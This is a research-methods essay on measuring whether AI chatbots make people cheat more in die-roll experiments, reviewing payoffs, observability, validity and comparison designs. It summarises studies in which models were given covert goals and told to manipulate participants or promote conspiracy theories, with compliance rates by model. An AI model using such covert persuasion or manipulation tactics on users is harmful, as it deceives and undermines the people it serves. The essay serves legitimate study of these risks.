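A newer trial, *Incentives and lying in the cheating game* (Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo, 2026), tests payoff size on Prolific, the panel that Leib and colleagues used for their experiment on AI advice. The researchers planned to recruit 1,250 people and assign 250 to each of five arms. Two arms offer a real prize for reporting a 5, $1 in one and $10 in the other, and two more ask people to imagine the same prizes. In the fifth, participants simply "win" by reporting the right number. The researchers expected 80% power to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in reported 5s, or about 14 points in the lying rate. Data collection was due to end on May 1, 2026, and the registry entry, last updated two days earlier, contains no results.

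Comparing real and imaginary prizes could be especially useful for AI research. If people claim as many 5s for an imaginary $1 as for a real $10, money may have little to do with the lying that small online experiments record.

### How much two AI experiments paid for a lie

AI experiments have offered very small rewards for lying. The table compares the die-roll payments in Leib and colleagues' experiment on AI advice with those in Köbis and colleagues' first experiment on delegation.

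| | Leib and colleagues | Köbis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a report of 1 to 6 | £0.50 to £3 | 1 to 6 US cents |
| Number of reports | 1 | 10 |
| Average total for honest reports | £1.75 | 35 cents |
| Total for always claiming a 6 | £3 | 60 cents |
| How much of this people received | The full amount, but only for a random 10% of participants | The amount reported |
| Expected gain from always claiming a 6 | 12.5p | 25 cents |
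| Expected gain per report | 12.5p | 2.5 cents |

The expected gain from lying was smaller in Leib and colleagues' experiment than in Köbis and colleagues', even though the top payment was £3 rather than 60 cents. Leib and colleagues used a one-in-ten lottery, which cut the expected gain to 12.5p, or about 16 US cents, compared with 25 cents in the other experiment. A lottery also changes the decision, because liars bear the lying cost whether or not they win, and they usually don't win. Someone with a lying cost of 50p would lie for a certain £2.50 but not for a one-in-ten chance of it, unless they valued that chance at more than its average payout of 25p.

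Which experiment tempted people more depends on how they experience repeated lies. If people feel bad about each false report, Köbis and colleagues' participants had little reason to lie, since each lie gained them only a few cents. If people decide once whether to cheat and then stop worrying about it, the total of 25 cents matters more. Abeler and colleagues found that people who report repeatedly claim less on average. Small payoffs may not be the only reason that about 95% of Köbis and colleagues' participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

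Within each experiment, the payoffs were the same in every arm, so they can't explain a difference between people who had contact with an AI and people who did not. But the size of that difference may not be the same at other payoffs. Suppose that 20% of people would lie to gain 12.5p, and another 10% would lie only for a larger gain of up to 30p. An AI system that lowered the gain each person required by 17.5p would raise lying from 20% to 30% when the payoff is 12.5p. If the payoff were £20, the same system would change the behaviour only of people who required between £20 and £20.18, and there might be none. An AI system that halved the gain each person required might have a large effect at both payoffs.

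### What a stored chat can reveal

Participants in Leib and colleagues' study read advice but could not reply to it, so they could not tell the adviser what they had rolled. In a live conversation, a participant can type that she rolled a 2 and ask whether to claim a 6. If the system stores the chat and she then reports a 6, the researchers have direct evidence that she lied.

Participants who realise this may cheat less, but only in the arm with the chatbot. For example, suppose 30% of the baseline group would lie after a losing roll. A chatbot's arguments might raise that to 40%, while worry about the stored chat brings it back to 30%. The experiment would show no effect even though the chatbot had made people more willing to lie. If the worry were stronger, the chatbot would seem to make people more honest.

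Worrying about being observed could have a large effect on cheating online. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* (2024) compares an online game in which the researcher can observe the outcome with one in which participants keep a number in mind. Observability had a particularly strong effect online, which made it harder to find significant differences between treatments. Gerlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across die-roll and puzzle experiments. When researchers tracked individual outcomes, the estimated share of liars was 36 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the type of task and the odds of an honest top score. Many of the experiments with tracking had misled participants into thinking that nobody was tracking them, but some may have suspected the truth. Because these comparisons are between different experiments, the tracking may not have caused the whole difference.

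Researchers can reduce the problem by having people roll after the chat, so that the conversation can't contain the result and everyone starts the chat in the same position. If people roll first, those with a 1 have much more to discuss than those with a 6, and they may type their result into the chat. The advantage of rolling first is that it shows how a chatbot influences someone who already knows what they would gain by lying.

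Even when participants roll the die after the chat, the chat can still contain evidence of a plan to cheat. A participant can write, "I'll say 6 whatever happens." A later report of 6 would then look like a lie even if it were true, so the participant may claim a 5 instead or decide to be honest. Using the think-of-a-number task after the chat would protect participants better, because no one could prove that a particular report was false, even with a written plan to cheat.

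Researchers could also store the chats separately from the reports, or not store them at all, though without a record they can't check what the chatbot said to people. Either approach protects the measurement of cheating only if participants believe researchers will follow it. Adding a group who chat with the same system about an unrelated subject would show whether a stored conversation discourages cheating in general, but it would not fully reproduce the worry of someone who has typed out a plan to lie.

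Online panels also link reports to people. Platforms such as Prolific give each participant an account identifier, which researchers need to pay a bonus that depends on the report. The identifier stays the same across studies, though it isn't a name. Participants who know that a lie can't be proved may still worry that a suspicious report will lose them a payment or a place in a later study. Abeler and colleagues introduced their coin envelopes partly because laboratory participants might fear being excluded from future experiments.

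Websites can also record behaviour that seems private. In the 2026 trial, Gneezy and colleagues planned to log whether participants clicked the link to an online die and whether they switched away from the survey. Neither record shows the number rolled. Someone who reports a 5 without opening the link may have rolled a die at home or made up the result.

Some people lie even when they have an account identifier. Gerlach and colleagues found about as much dishonesty in online and telephone experiments as in laboratories, although standardised reports in coin-flip tasks were 0.24 lower online. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who have account identifiers, were more likely to lie than students. These groups differ in many ways besides the use of an identifier, so the comparisons don't show how much the identifier itself matters.

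A chatbot experiment could measure how anonymous participants feel by asking everyone, after they report, how likely they think it is that the researchers know their true roll. If people in the chatbot arm think this is more likely than people in the baseline do, a difference in cheating may reflect that belief as well as anything the chatbot told them.

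## Whether laboratory cheating measures real dishonesty

Suppose that 20% of a baseline group lie about a die roll, and 30% lie after talking to a chatbot. Someone who concludes that the chatbot would also make people more dishonest at work or on their tax returns is relying on four claims:

1. The two groups' reports differ because people misreport differently.
2. The misreports are dishonest acts, and not moves in what people take to be a game.
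3. People who cheat in the task also tend to cheat elsewhere.
4. Whatever changes cheating in the task would also change it elsewhere.

Most research on whether behavior in these tasks is related to behavior in ordinary life has tested the third claim, but some researchers write as if it established the fourth.

### From different reports to more lying

Even a large difference between randomly assigned groups could come partly from mistakes such as forgetting or misunderstanding. Albertazzi (2021), in *Individual cheating in the lab*, used a task that exposes every false report. Participants saw 60 colour names on a screen for five seconds and mentally picked one. Three new lists of four colours then appeared, worth £1, £3 and £5. Participants could claim the payoff of the list that contained their colour, or say that none did and get nothing. None of the twelve new colours had been among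 the original 60, so every claim to a payoff was false.

Of the 249 participants, 40% claimed £5, 15% claimed £3 and 4% claimed £1. People who had forgotten their colour and were guessing would have chosen the four options about equally often, so forgetting doesn't explain this pattern. Few participants realised that nobody's colour was in the new lists. When Albertazzi paid them to estimate how many participants in 100 would find their colour there, only about 6% gave an answer close to zero.

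The same people played a version of the think-of-a-number task with five colours, where an honest group would report a match 20% of the time. About 60% reported one, which implies that half of them were prepared to lie. That is close to the 59% who lied in the list task, so estimates based on known odds seem roughly right.

Even a real difference in reports between arms can mislead if different kinds of people drop out of each arm. If honest participants find a chatbot's advice distasteful and leave the study, those who remain will report a higher share of 6s even though the chatbot made nobody less honest. Researchers therefore need to report how many people left each arm after random assignment.

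### Dishonest acts or moves in a game

Participants may see a die-roll task as a puzzle in which the clever answer is 6. The many people who give up money to report honestly evidently don't see it that way, but we can't infer from their honesty how the people who lie see it.

Albertazzi's participants had a second chance to cheat, and far fewer took it. They claimed their earnings a few days after the session on a paper form, where they could enter any whole number of pounds from £5 to £26. A hidden code let Albertazzi compare each claim with the person's true earnings without learning anyone's name. One group left the form in a locker and later collected their cash there. About 66% of that group had lied in the list task, but just under 19% overstated their earnings. Another group handed the form to the experimenter in person. In that group, 54% had lied in the list task and 5% overstated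 their earnings.

The experimenter provided the money both times, so concern for the victim can't explain the drop in cheating. Albertazzi suggests that claiming unearned pay feels like stealing, while a false claim about a colour is only a lie about a chance event. Having days to think about the form may also have made people more honest. Many people who will lie about a random outcome for £5 won't lie about their pay, even anonymously.

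A chatbot could also change how people understand the task. If it tells a participant that the experimenters expect everyone to report a 6, she may report one without becoming more willing to do something she thinks is wrong. Researchers could check for this by asking people in every arm, after they report, whether a false report breaks the rules.

### Whether people who cheat in the task also cheat elsewhere

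The best-known evidence comes from public transport in Lyon. For *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (2016, published in a journal in 2018), Dai, Galeotti and Villeval recruited 244 passengers without monthly passes as they got off trams and buses. Recruiters asked them to keep their tickets to exchange for a free day pass, which gave the researchers a reason to ask for the tickets at the end, and 102 passengers had no valid one. Each passenger also rolled a die inside a sealed cup and reported which of three equally likely colours came up. Reporting blue paid nothing, yellow €3 and red €5.

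Among passengers without a ticket, 64% claimed to have rolled red, compared with 46% of those with one. The standardised reports were 0.61 for the ticketless passengers and 0.36 for the ticket holders. By the full-liar formula, about 46% of the ticketless passengers would have claimed red whatever they rolled, compared with 19% of the ticket holders.

The difference between the groups is large, but claiming red is a weak predictor of whether any one passenger had a ticket. Half of the people who claimed red had no ticket, compared with 42% of the whole sample. The correlation between claiming red and having no ticket is only about 0.18. Luck in the die rolls weakens the correlation, and a missing ticket on one day is a rough measure of someone's habits.

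Dai and colleagues then ran the die task with students and overpaid 93 of them by €5. Of the 78 who kept the extra money, 65% claimed red, compared with 40% of the 15 who reported the error. With so few students reporting the error, the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and some of those who kept the money may not have counted it.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2014; journal version 2017), Hanna and Wang studied 165 government nurses in the Indian state of Karnataka. Each nurse rolled a die 42 times and earned more sweets for higher numbers. Between 2010 and 2012, inspectors had made nine rounds of surprise visits to the nurses' health centres and recorded who was there. Nurses with dice totals above the median were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent. When Hanna and Wang used the exact totals, attendance was three points lower for each standard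 deviation increase in the total, but this was significant only at the 10% level.

A nurse's dice total did not predict whether the doctor at the same centre came to work, so badly run centres probably don't explain the link between nurses' totals and their own absence. Much of the variation in the totals must be luck. The median nurse reported 152 points, only five more than the median for honest reports, and honest totals would vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 11. This noise probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

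In *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct* (2015, journal version 2018), Cohn and Maréchal gave 162 pupils at two Swiss schools ten coins each, worth half a franc apiece. The pupils tossed the coins in private and could keep those that landed heads. They kept 63% of the coins. Teachers, who weren't in the room, rated each pupil on disrupting lessons, not doing homework and being absent. Pupils who took ten coins scored about half a standard deviation worse on the combined rating than pupils who took five.

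Few pupils differed by as much as five coins. A difference of one standard deviation (just under two coins) was associated with misconduct about 0.2 standard deviations worse. Age, sex, nationality, school level, parents' education and two intelligence tests explained 31% of the variation in misconduct, and adding the number of coins raised this to 33%. The raw correlation between coins and absence was not significant. A pupil who disrupts a lesson breaks a rule but deceives nobody, so the coins may have measured a general readiness to break rules more than dishonesty.

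The strongest correlation comes from *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?* (Potters and Stoop, 2016). The researchers paid participants by bank transfer and deliberately overpaid some of them, then emailed everyone the correct amount and asked whether the money had arrived. Participants who had claimed more in a version of the think-of-a-number task were less likely to mention the overpayment, with a correlation of 0.31. According to a reader's notes on the paper, 102 people took part, and the researchers overpaid the 25 highest and 25 lowest scorers. If so, the correlation among all participants would probably be lower, because leaving out the middle of a group makes a relationship look stronger.

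Albertazzi found almost no link between lying in the list task and overclaiming pay. The correlation was 0.04 among the 123 people who used lockers and 0.08 among the 103 who met the experimenter. The 95% interval for the locker group, about −0.14 to 0.22, excludes Potters and Stoop's 0.31 but is compatible with the correlations of about 0.2 from Lyon and the Swiss schools. Only about 23 people in the locker group and five in the experimenter group overclaimed, so there was little overclaiming for the list task to predict.

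In the locker group, overclaiming had a correlation of 0.16 with reported matches in the think-of-a-colour task, significant only at the 10% level. Researchers cannot tell liars from honest winners in this task, so it would be odd if it predicted behaviour better than a task in which they can detect every lie. The difference between the two correlations may well be due to chance.

Links between laboratory tasks can be weak too. Hanna and Wang gave 669 Indian students both the 42 die rolls and a sender–receiver game. Students who lied in all three rounds of the game tended to report higher dice totals, but the relationship was not significant (p = 0.15). In the game, students could cheat one another and staff could see their messages, whereas students who misreported their die rolls cheated only the experimenters, and staff could not see the rolls. Dai and colleagues also describe a study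 by the economist John List in which market traders' cheating at the market had little relation to their behaviour in an abstract laboratory task, though that comparison included only 17 dishonest sellers.

Psychologists have argued over whether laboratory cheating measures real dishonesty since 1928, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May concluded from tests on schoolchildren that cheating in one situation does not predict cheating in another. Newer results suggest that it does, but weakly. A correlation of 0.2 between two measures means that one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other.

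### Why a treatment effect may not carry over

Leib and colleagues cite the fare-dodging and absence studies as evidence that the die-roll task has good external validity, meaning its results hold outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues call the task rigorously validated, citing fare-dodging, school misconduct and deceptive selling. All of these findings are about differences between people, so they don't show that advice or a chatbot that increases cheating in the task would increase it anywhere else.

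A die-roll task may predict who cheats in daily life without showing whether a chatbot changes that behaviour. Similarly, a vocabulary test may predict pupils' grades, but giving pupils the answers raises their scores without improving their grades. Suppose that 40% of fare-dodgers and 20% of other passengers lie about their roll, and that a chatbot then points out that nobody can see the die. If this raises lying by ten percentage points in both groups, the difference between them is still 20 points, and the task predicts fare-dodging about as well as before. But the chatbot told passengers nothing new about ticket inspections, so their fare-dodging may not change.

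Dai and colleagues conclude that their results should increase confidence in using laboratory tasks to find out which incentives, sanctions and moral appeals deter dishonesty in ordinary life. But one of their results is a reason for caution. They also recruited 35 passengers who had just paid a fine for travelling without a ticket, and only 43% of them claimed red, compared with 64% of the other ticketless passengers. In a second task, passengers decided whether to buy a ticket for an imaginary bus, knowing there would be no inspections. The fined passengers skipped the fare 42% of the time, about as often as the other ticketless passengers (45%).

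If the fine made the fare-dodgers who came in to pay it more honest about the die, the effect did not extend to a bus game they played on the same tablet in the same session. The researchers couldn't assign fines at random, so people who come in to pay may already be more honest than other fare-dodgers. Dai and colleagues doubt this explanation, since more honest people should also have bought more tickets in the game.

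A treatment might also have the same average effect in two settings even if different people cheat in each. The most direct way to find out is to test the same treatment in both. Olivier Armantier and Amadou Boly did this for bribery, using laboratory experiments and a field experiment in Burkina Faso, where people hired to mark exams didn't know they were in a study. Dai and colleagues report that the treatments had effects of similar direction and size in both. This is more direct evidence that laboratory effects carry over to the field than any correlation between individuals' cheating in the two settings could be. However, bribery involves two people cheating together and may respond to different influences from a private lie.

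A chatbot experiment could use Albertazzi's payment form as a second measure. Participants would talk to the chatbot, report a die roll, and claim their earnings from a locker days later. Because the researcher can see each false claim, detecting a rise in overclaiming from 19% to 29% would take about 280 people per arm. Unreported overpayments would be less suitable for detecting an increase, because 84% of Dai and colleagues' overpaid students kept the money without any encouragement.

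### Paid reports and survey answers

Researchers use the term "self-report" for two kinds of evidence. In a private-report task, the report is the behaviour being measured. In a survey, people describe what they have done, how guilty they feel or what they intend to do, and they usually earn the same whatever they answer.

Tasks that pay people according to what they report can show how much a group lied, but not why. Survey answers can suggest reasons, such as guilt or fear of exposure, but participants have more reason to answer falsely if they have more to hide.

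In the Lyon study, 33 of the 102 passengers without a ticket said they never travelled without one. These 33 claimed red as often as the ticketless passengers who admitted to dodging fares, at 64% in both groups. In the bus game, where the researchers could see every choice, the 33 skipped the fare 23% of the time, compared with 55% for those who admitted to dodging fares. Dai and colleagues suggest that the 33 cared about their image and behaved better when the researchers could check.

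Admissions of fare-dodging seem more informative than denials, because people have little reason to falsely admit to it. Among everyone recruited at the stops, 3% of those who said they dodged at least three fares in ten reported blue, the outcome that paid nothing, compared with 15% of those who said they never dodged fares.

Questions about attitudes were worse predictors. Hanna and Wang asked the nurses whether they agreed with four statements about bribery and success, including one about whether a business in India can operate without bribes. The answers predicted neither the nurses' dice totals nor their absence from work.

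People may also describe their own conduct more kindly than others would. In one of Köbis and colleagues' experiments, participants wrote instructions for someone or something else to report die rolls for them. Participants classed 25% of their own instructions as requests to cheat, while independent human readers classed 40% that way. Some instructions were vague, so participants weren't necessarily lying about what they had meant.

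An AI system could change people's survey answers about cheating without changing how much they cheat. A chatbot that reassures its users might make them feel less guilty about cheating they would have done anyway, or more willing to admit it. The same caution applies to intentions people report after talking to a flattering chatbot. To show that a chatbot leads more people to cheat, researchers need to give them a chance to cheat.

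### Failed replications and a retraction

Some of the best-known ways of making people more honest have not worked when retested. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported an experiment in which students recalled either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, and then scored their own number puzzles. Among students who could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average than those who had recalled books. The researchers proposed that a moral reminder makes it harder to cheat and still feel honest.

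Bruno Verschuere and colleagues organised a repeat of the Ten Commandments experiment in 25 laboratories and published the results in 2018. The main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 of the laboratories. On average, those who recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles than those who recalled books, with a 95% interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. An effect close to the original size is very unlikely under these conditions. A chatbot that reminds users to be honest gives them a similar treatment, so a small study that finds a large benefit deserves suspicion.

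In 2012, Mazar, Ariely and three other researchers reported that people were more honest on forms when they signed at the top, before filling them in, than when they signed at the bottom. One of their three experiments used the mileage that customers reported to a car insurer. In 2020, the same five researchers and two colleagues published six new studies that found no benefit from signing first, and they posted the original insurance data.

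Data Colada showed in 2021 that those data were fabricated. The distances customers had supposedly driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021. In 2023, Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in one of the paper's laboratory experiments.

These failures concern claims that a brief intervention changes how much people lie, and experiments on AI advice and conversation test claims of the same kind. The failures don't cast doubt on the finding that some people lie in private-report tasks, which many independent groups have reproduced.

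Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data, makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. It also leaves a public record of studies that never appear in a journal. Leib and colleagues preregistered their experiment and posted the data. They planned to generate the AI advice with GPT-2, an early language model, but switched to the larger GPT-J and disclosed the change, so readers can compare the plan with what they did.

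Open data let other researchers re-analyse a result and look for errors or fabrication. Outsiders couldn't examine the individual mileages until the researchers posted them, eight years after the paper appeared. But researchers can still post invented data, and convincing die rolls are easier to invent than convincing mileages. Independent replication offers better protection, because a second team collects its own data.

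## What counts as influence by an AI, and how to isolate it

In a cheating experiment, an AI system's influence is the difference in reports between people randomly assigned to have contact with it and people randomly assigned to a stated comparison group. If 30% of people lie after talking to a chatbot and 20% lie with no contact, the chatbot's influence relative to no contact is ten percentage points. The AI can have influence without deceiving anyone or pursuing a goal. The definition applies only to groups, because a particular person who lies after a chat might have lied anyway.

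A conversation is harder to study in an experiment than a fixed text. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that researchers can assign people to a chatbot but not to a conversation, because each participant helps to write it. They imagine a chatbot told to be rude. A therapist calms it down, while an internet troll trades insults with it, so two people in the same arm have very different conversations. In a cheating experiment, someone who already plans to lie may ask the chatbot for an excuse, while an honest person asks about the rules. If researchers compared people who received an excuse with people who didn't, excuses would seem to cause lying even if they had no effect. The fair comparison is between everyone assigned to the chatbot and everyone assigned to the comparison arm, whatever they talked about.

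A comparison of everyone assigned to each arm includes people who never discussed the relevant subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot had covert instructions to argue about universal basic income when the subject came up. It never came up for 40% of the treatment group, even after the researchers added suggested topics to the homepage. The difference between the arms therefore measures the effect of giving people such a chatbot, whether or not the subject comes up. If the chatbot affected only the other 60%, its average effect on them was the overall effect divided by 0.6.

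### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison arm | What the difference from an AI advice arm includes |
|---|---|
| No contact | Everything about the chat, including the advice, the time it takes, its effect on mood and the existence of a record |
| Unrelated chat of equal length | What the AI tells people about the decision |
| Static text with the same content | The back-and-forth, and the AI's ability to adapt to the person |
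| Matched human advice | Whatever separates AI advisers from human ones, including what people believe about each |

Comparison with a no-contact arm gives the total effect of contact with the AI only if the arms differ in nothing else. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. People in the advice arms stated a provisional split before their chat, while people who got no advice made a single decision. Any difference between them could come partly from stating a preference early. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, avoided this by asking everyone which way they were leaning, including people who would not get a chat.

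Having a control group chat with an AI about an unrelated topic accounts for the effects of spending time, having company and typing to a machine. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, control participants talked to an AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. But if small talk itself changes how much people cheat, this comparison would miss that effect, because it cancels out whatever the two chats share.

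Comparing a chat with a static text tests whether conversation itself adds to an AI's influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), chats with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models. A chat can contain far more than 200 words of argument, so some of that advantage may come from the amount of material. A closer comparison would be to show each reader the AI's side of another participant's chat, which has the same content but doesn't respond to the reader.

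Researchers can match human and AI advice in two ways. Leib and colleagues matched the texts, which isolates the effect of authorship. They removed texts over 100 words, had two coders check that the rest were coherent and gave clear advice, and drew 20 at random for each combination of author and message. Maier and colleagues matched the instructions and let the advisers write what they liked, which compares what people and machines do when asked for help. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the humans wrote 65.

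Live human advisers also make random assignment harder. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a clean split, with 20% of quiz takers working alone, 40% chatting with a human persuader and 40% with an AI. But in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers moved people to the AI arm if no human partner appeared within three minutes. These people made up 66 of the 141 in that arm and may have differed from the rest, for instance by taking part at quieter times. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that people assigned to a human were also less often matched with a partner, but this did not affect whom the researchers analysed. Some participants also doubt that a human partner is human.

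### Default models and instructed models

Experiments can test a default model, which behaves as it normally does for users, or an instructed model, which the experimenters set up to push people in one direction. Testing a default model can show whether ordinary use changes cheating, while testing an instructed model can show what might happen if a company or a criminal used AI to encourage cheating, but not how often ordinary chatbots do so. Leib and colleagues used an instructed model for the dishonest AI advice in their experiment, training it on texts by people who stood to earn £3 if a reader reported a 6.

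Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of mostly paid decisions, drawn from a set of 30. They assigned each decision to one of three conditions: no chat, a chat with a bot meant to resemble products like ChatGPT, or a chat with the same bot after it was also instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. To check that the ordinary version was typical, they sent its standard opening messages to 102 other models and found that its sycophancy was about average.

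The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Adding an instruction that made the chatbot more sycophantic raised the 29 points to 59 and weakened this convergence, but did not push people further apart than having no chat. Testing only the more sycophantic version would have given a misleading picture of ordinary use. None of the 30 decisions gave people a chance to misreport a private outcome, so the results do not show how either version affects cheating.

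### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topic was a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. In one arm, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information. People in the third arm read flip cards, which also favoured one side. The study had no arm that used the default model without such instructions.

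The researchers measured participants' beliefs before and after, then gave them a chance to act on those beliefs. In the policy studies, participants could donate part of a £3, $3 or ₹180 bonus to a campaign group that shared their final view. In the finance studies, they could invest an extra bonus in the strategy they had chosen, and in the health studies, they could trade bonus money for a supplement trial. The percentages below come from the published counts.

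| Decision about bonus money | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to a campaign group | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Invested the extra bonus | 62.3% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

Only the investment result was statistically significant. The finance results include 1,020 people from the flip-card arm but about 1,145 from each AI arm. If everyone was equally likely to join each arm, a split this uneven would happen by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments, so uneven dropout or exclusions may have contributed.

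The results for beliefs show how much the comparison arm matters. Among people whose initial view was neutral or already matched the AI's goal, the AI without manipulative instructions strengthened the view of 42% in finance and 50% in health, compared with 17% and 58% for the flip cards. The AI therefore had a large positive influence in finance and a negative one in health relative to the cards, even though it strengthened a larger share of people's views in health.

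Manipulating more often did not reliably make the model more successful. In the policy studies, 30.3% of its responses contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The two versions did not differ significantly on any outcome in those studies, although the manipulative instructions increased some belief changes in finance and health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more.

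These correlations don't show which tactics work. The model may have appealed to fear mainly when people resisted, which would make fear look ineffective. The cue labels are also imperfect, because they came from another language model that agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples. The comparison between the two AI arms is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. The study offers a way to measure paid behaviour after a chat, but it doesn't estimate cheating, because none of its outcomes involved dishonesty by participants.

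### Why refusals belong in the estimate

Models sometimes refuse to follow instructions or do the opposite. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. One of their four experiments compared models from different companies. The table shows the results when the models were told to promote the theory.

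| Model | Chats in which it tried to promote the theory | Average change in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 |

When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of chats and refused outright in another 15.6%. The researchers kept these chats in their main analysis, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. Dropping them would have hidden the most important fact about GPT-5.2, that ordering it to spread conspiracy theories would usually produce the opposite result.

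Dropping refusals can also undo the random assignment. A model may be more likely to refuse people who describe a plan openly or ask pointed questions, and those people may differ from the rest in how readily they change their minds. In another of the experiments, the older GPT-4o was told to promote the theory using only true information, and it tried to in 85% of chats. Belief rose by an average of 4.6 points across all chats, but fell by 14.4 points in the chats where the model didn't try. Counting only the chats in which it complied would raise the estimate to nearly 8 points.

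Suppose a model has instructions to encourage cheating but follows them in only one chat in five. Cheating rises from 20% to 30% in those chats and doesn't change in the others. Averaged over all chats, the model's influence is two percentage points. The ten-point rise in the chats where it complied is a rough guide to how much influence it could have if someone removed its safeguards.

Costello and colleagues measured each person's belief before and after the chat. They didn't include a control group without persuasion because earlier studies had found almost no change after unrelated chats. Cheating experiments can't safely leave out this group, because people tend to claim more the second time they do a die-roll task.

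### Five routes to more cheating

Contact with an AI could increase cheating in at least five ways, and researchers can try to separate them by varying what the AI tells people.

A chatbot may make people less afraid of being caught by pointing out that nobody can check their reports. If so, its effect on dishonesty should shrink when every participant reads the same point in the instructions.

A chatbot may also supply a justification, for example that the researchers have already set the money aside. This makes it easier for people to cheat and still think well of themselves. Researchers could test this by having two versions of the AI recommend the same report, with only one version giving a justification.

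People may infer from the AI's advice that most others cheat. Leib and colleagues note that readers might treat AI advice as a summary of what many people think, because language models learn from so much human writing. This belief could increase cheating by making lying feel more normal. It could also reduce cheating, because people who want to look honest may avoid claiming to have rolled a 6 if they think most people who claim one are lying.

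An AI that recommends cheating also gives people someone to share the blame with. Explaining the rules should not have this effect, so researchers could compare an AI that lists the arguments for cheating with one that lists the same arguments and then recommends cheating.

Finally, people may guess what the experimenter wants. If researchers provide a chatbot that recommends reporting a 6, participants may conclude that the researchers don't mind false reports. This would increase cheating in the experiment, but we would learn little about chatbots that people use at home. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such guesses matter little in online experiments, but their participants were rating a belief. In a cheating task, the experimenter makes the rule and provides the money. Telling participants in every arm that a false report breaks the rules would make this misunderstanding less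 likely.

After participants had reported their results, Leib and colleagues asked them how acceptable, common and justifiable over-reporting was, and how they divided responsibility between themselves and the adviser. These answers can suggest how the advice influenced reporting but can't establish it, because someone who has just lied has a reason to call lying common or justified.

### Three hard cases

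Suppose an AI truthfully tells people that nobody can verify their die roll, and more of them then claim a 6. The AI has influenced them, even though it recommended nothing. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. A true and relevant fact need not do that, so an AI can increase cheating without manipulating anyone. If the same sentence on a printed page increases cheating just as much, the AI has an influence compared with no contact, but none compared with static text.

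Suppose 20% of people lie with no AI contact, 24% after a pleasant chat with an AI about pets that never mentions the task, and 30% after a chat about the task. The chat about pets has an influence of four percentage points, perhaps because it relaxed people or distracted them from the rules. The chat about the task has an influence of ten points compared with no contact and six compared with the chat about pets. Both figures are correct, so researchers need to state which comparison they are using.

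The hardest case is a user who asks for an excuse to cheat, because that person may have already decided to lie. The transcript alone therefore can't establish whether the AI influenced them. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot that behave identically until a user asks for an excuse, when one version offers it and the other declines. Because the versions don't differ before the request, researchers can fairly limit the comparison to people who asked. If both groups lie equally often, the excuses made no difference. If the group that received excuses lies more, the AI influenced them even though they asked for the excuses.

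### A complete design

An experiment to find out whether an ordinary chatbot increases cheating could have four arms:

| Arm | What happens before the report |
|---|---|
| Baseline | No contact with an AI or other adviser |
| Unrelated chat | Four minutes with a default model about cats and dogs |
| Default advice | Four minutes with the same model about the coming task |
| Instructed advice | The same, but the model has instructions to encourage a false report using only true statements |

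The main comparison is between default advice and the baseline. The unrelated chat helps to explain any difference, and the instructed model shows whether the task can detect the effect of an AI that is trying to increase cheating. Adding static text or human advice as conditions would answer further questions, but each would require several hundred more participants.

Participants read the rules and pass the comprehension questions before random assignment, so these checks can't remove different kinds of people from different arms. In both advice arms, the chat opens with a standard message that repeats the rules and asks for advice. It doesn't mention that lies are undetectable, because that would build one of the five routes into the treatment. The researchers record the exact version of the model because it can change without warning, as when Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro during Costello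 and colleagues' data collection.

After the chat, participants do the think-of-a-number task with a die at home, so the transcript doesn't record the true outcome. A match pays £2 and anything else pays nothing. Participants then answer questions about whether others cheat, whether a false report breaks the rules, what the researchers wanted, and how likely the researchers are to know the truth.

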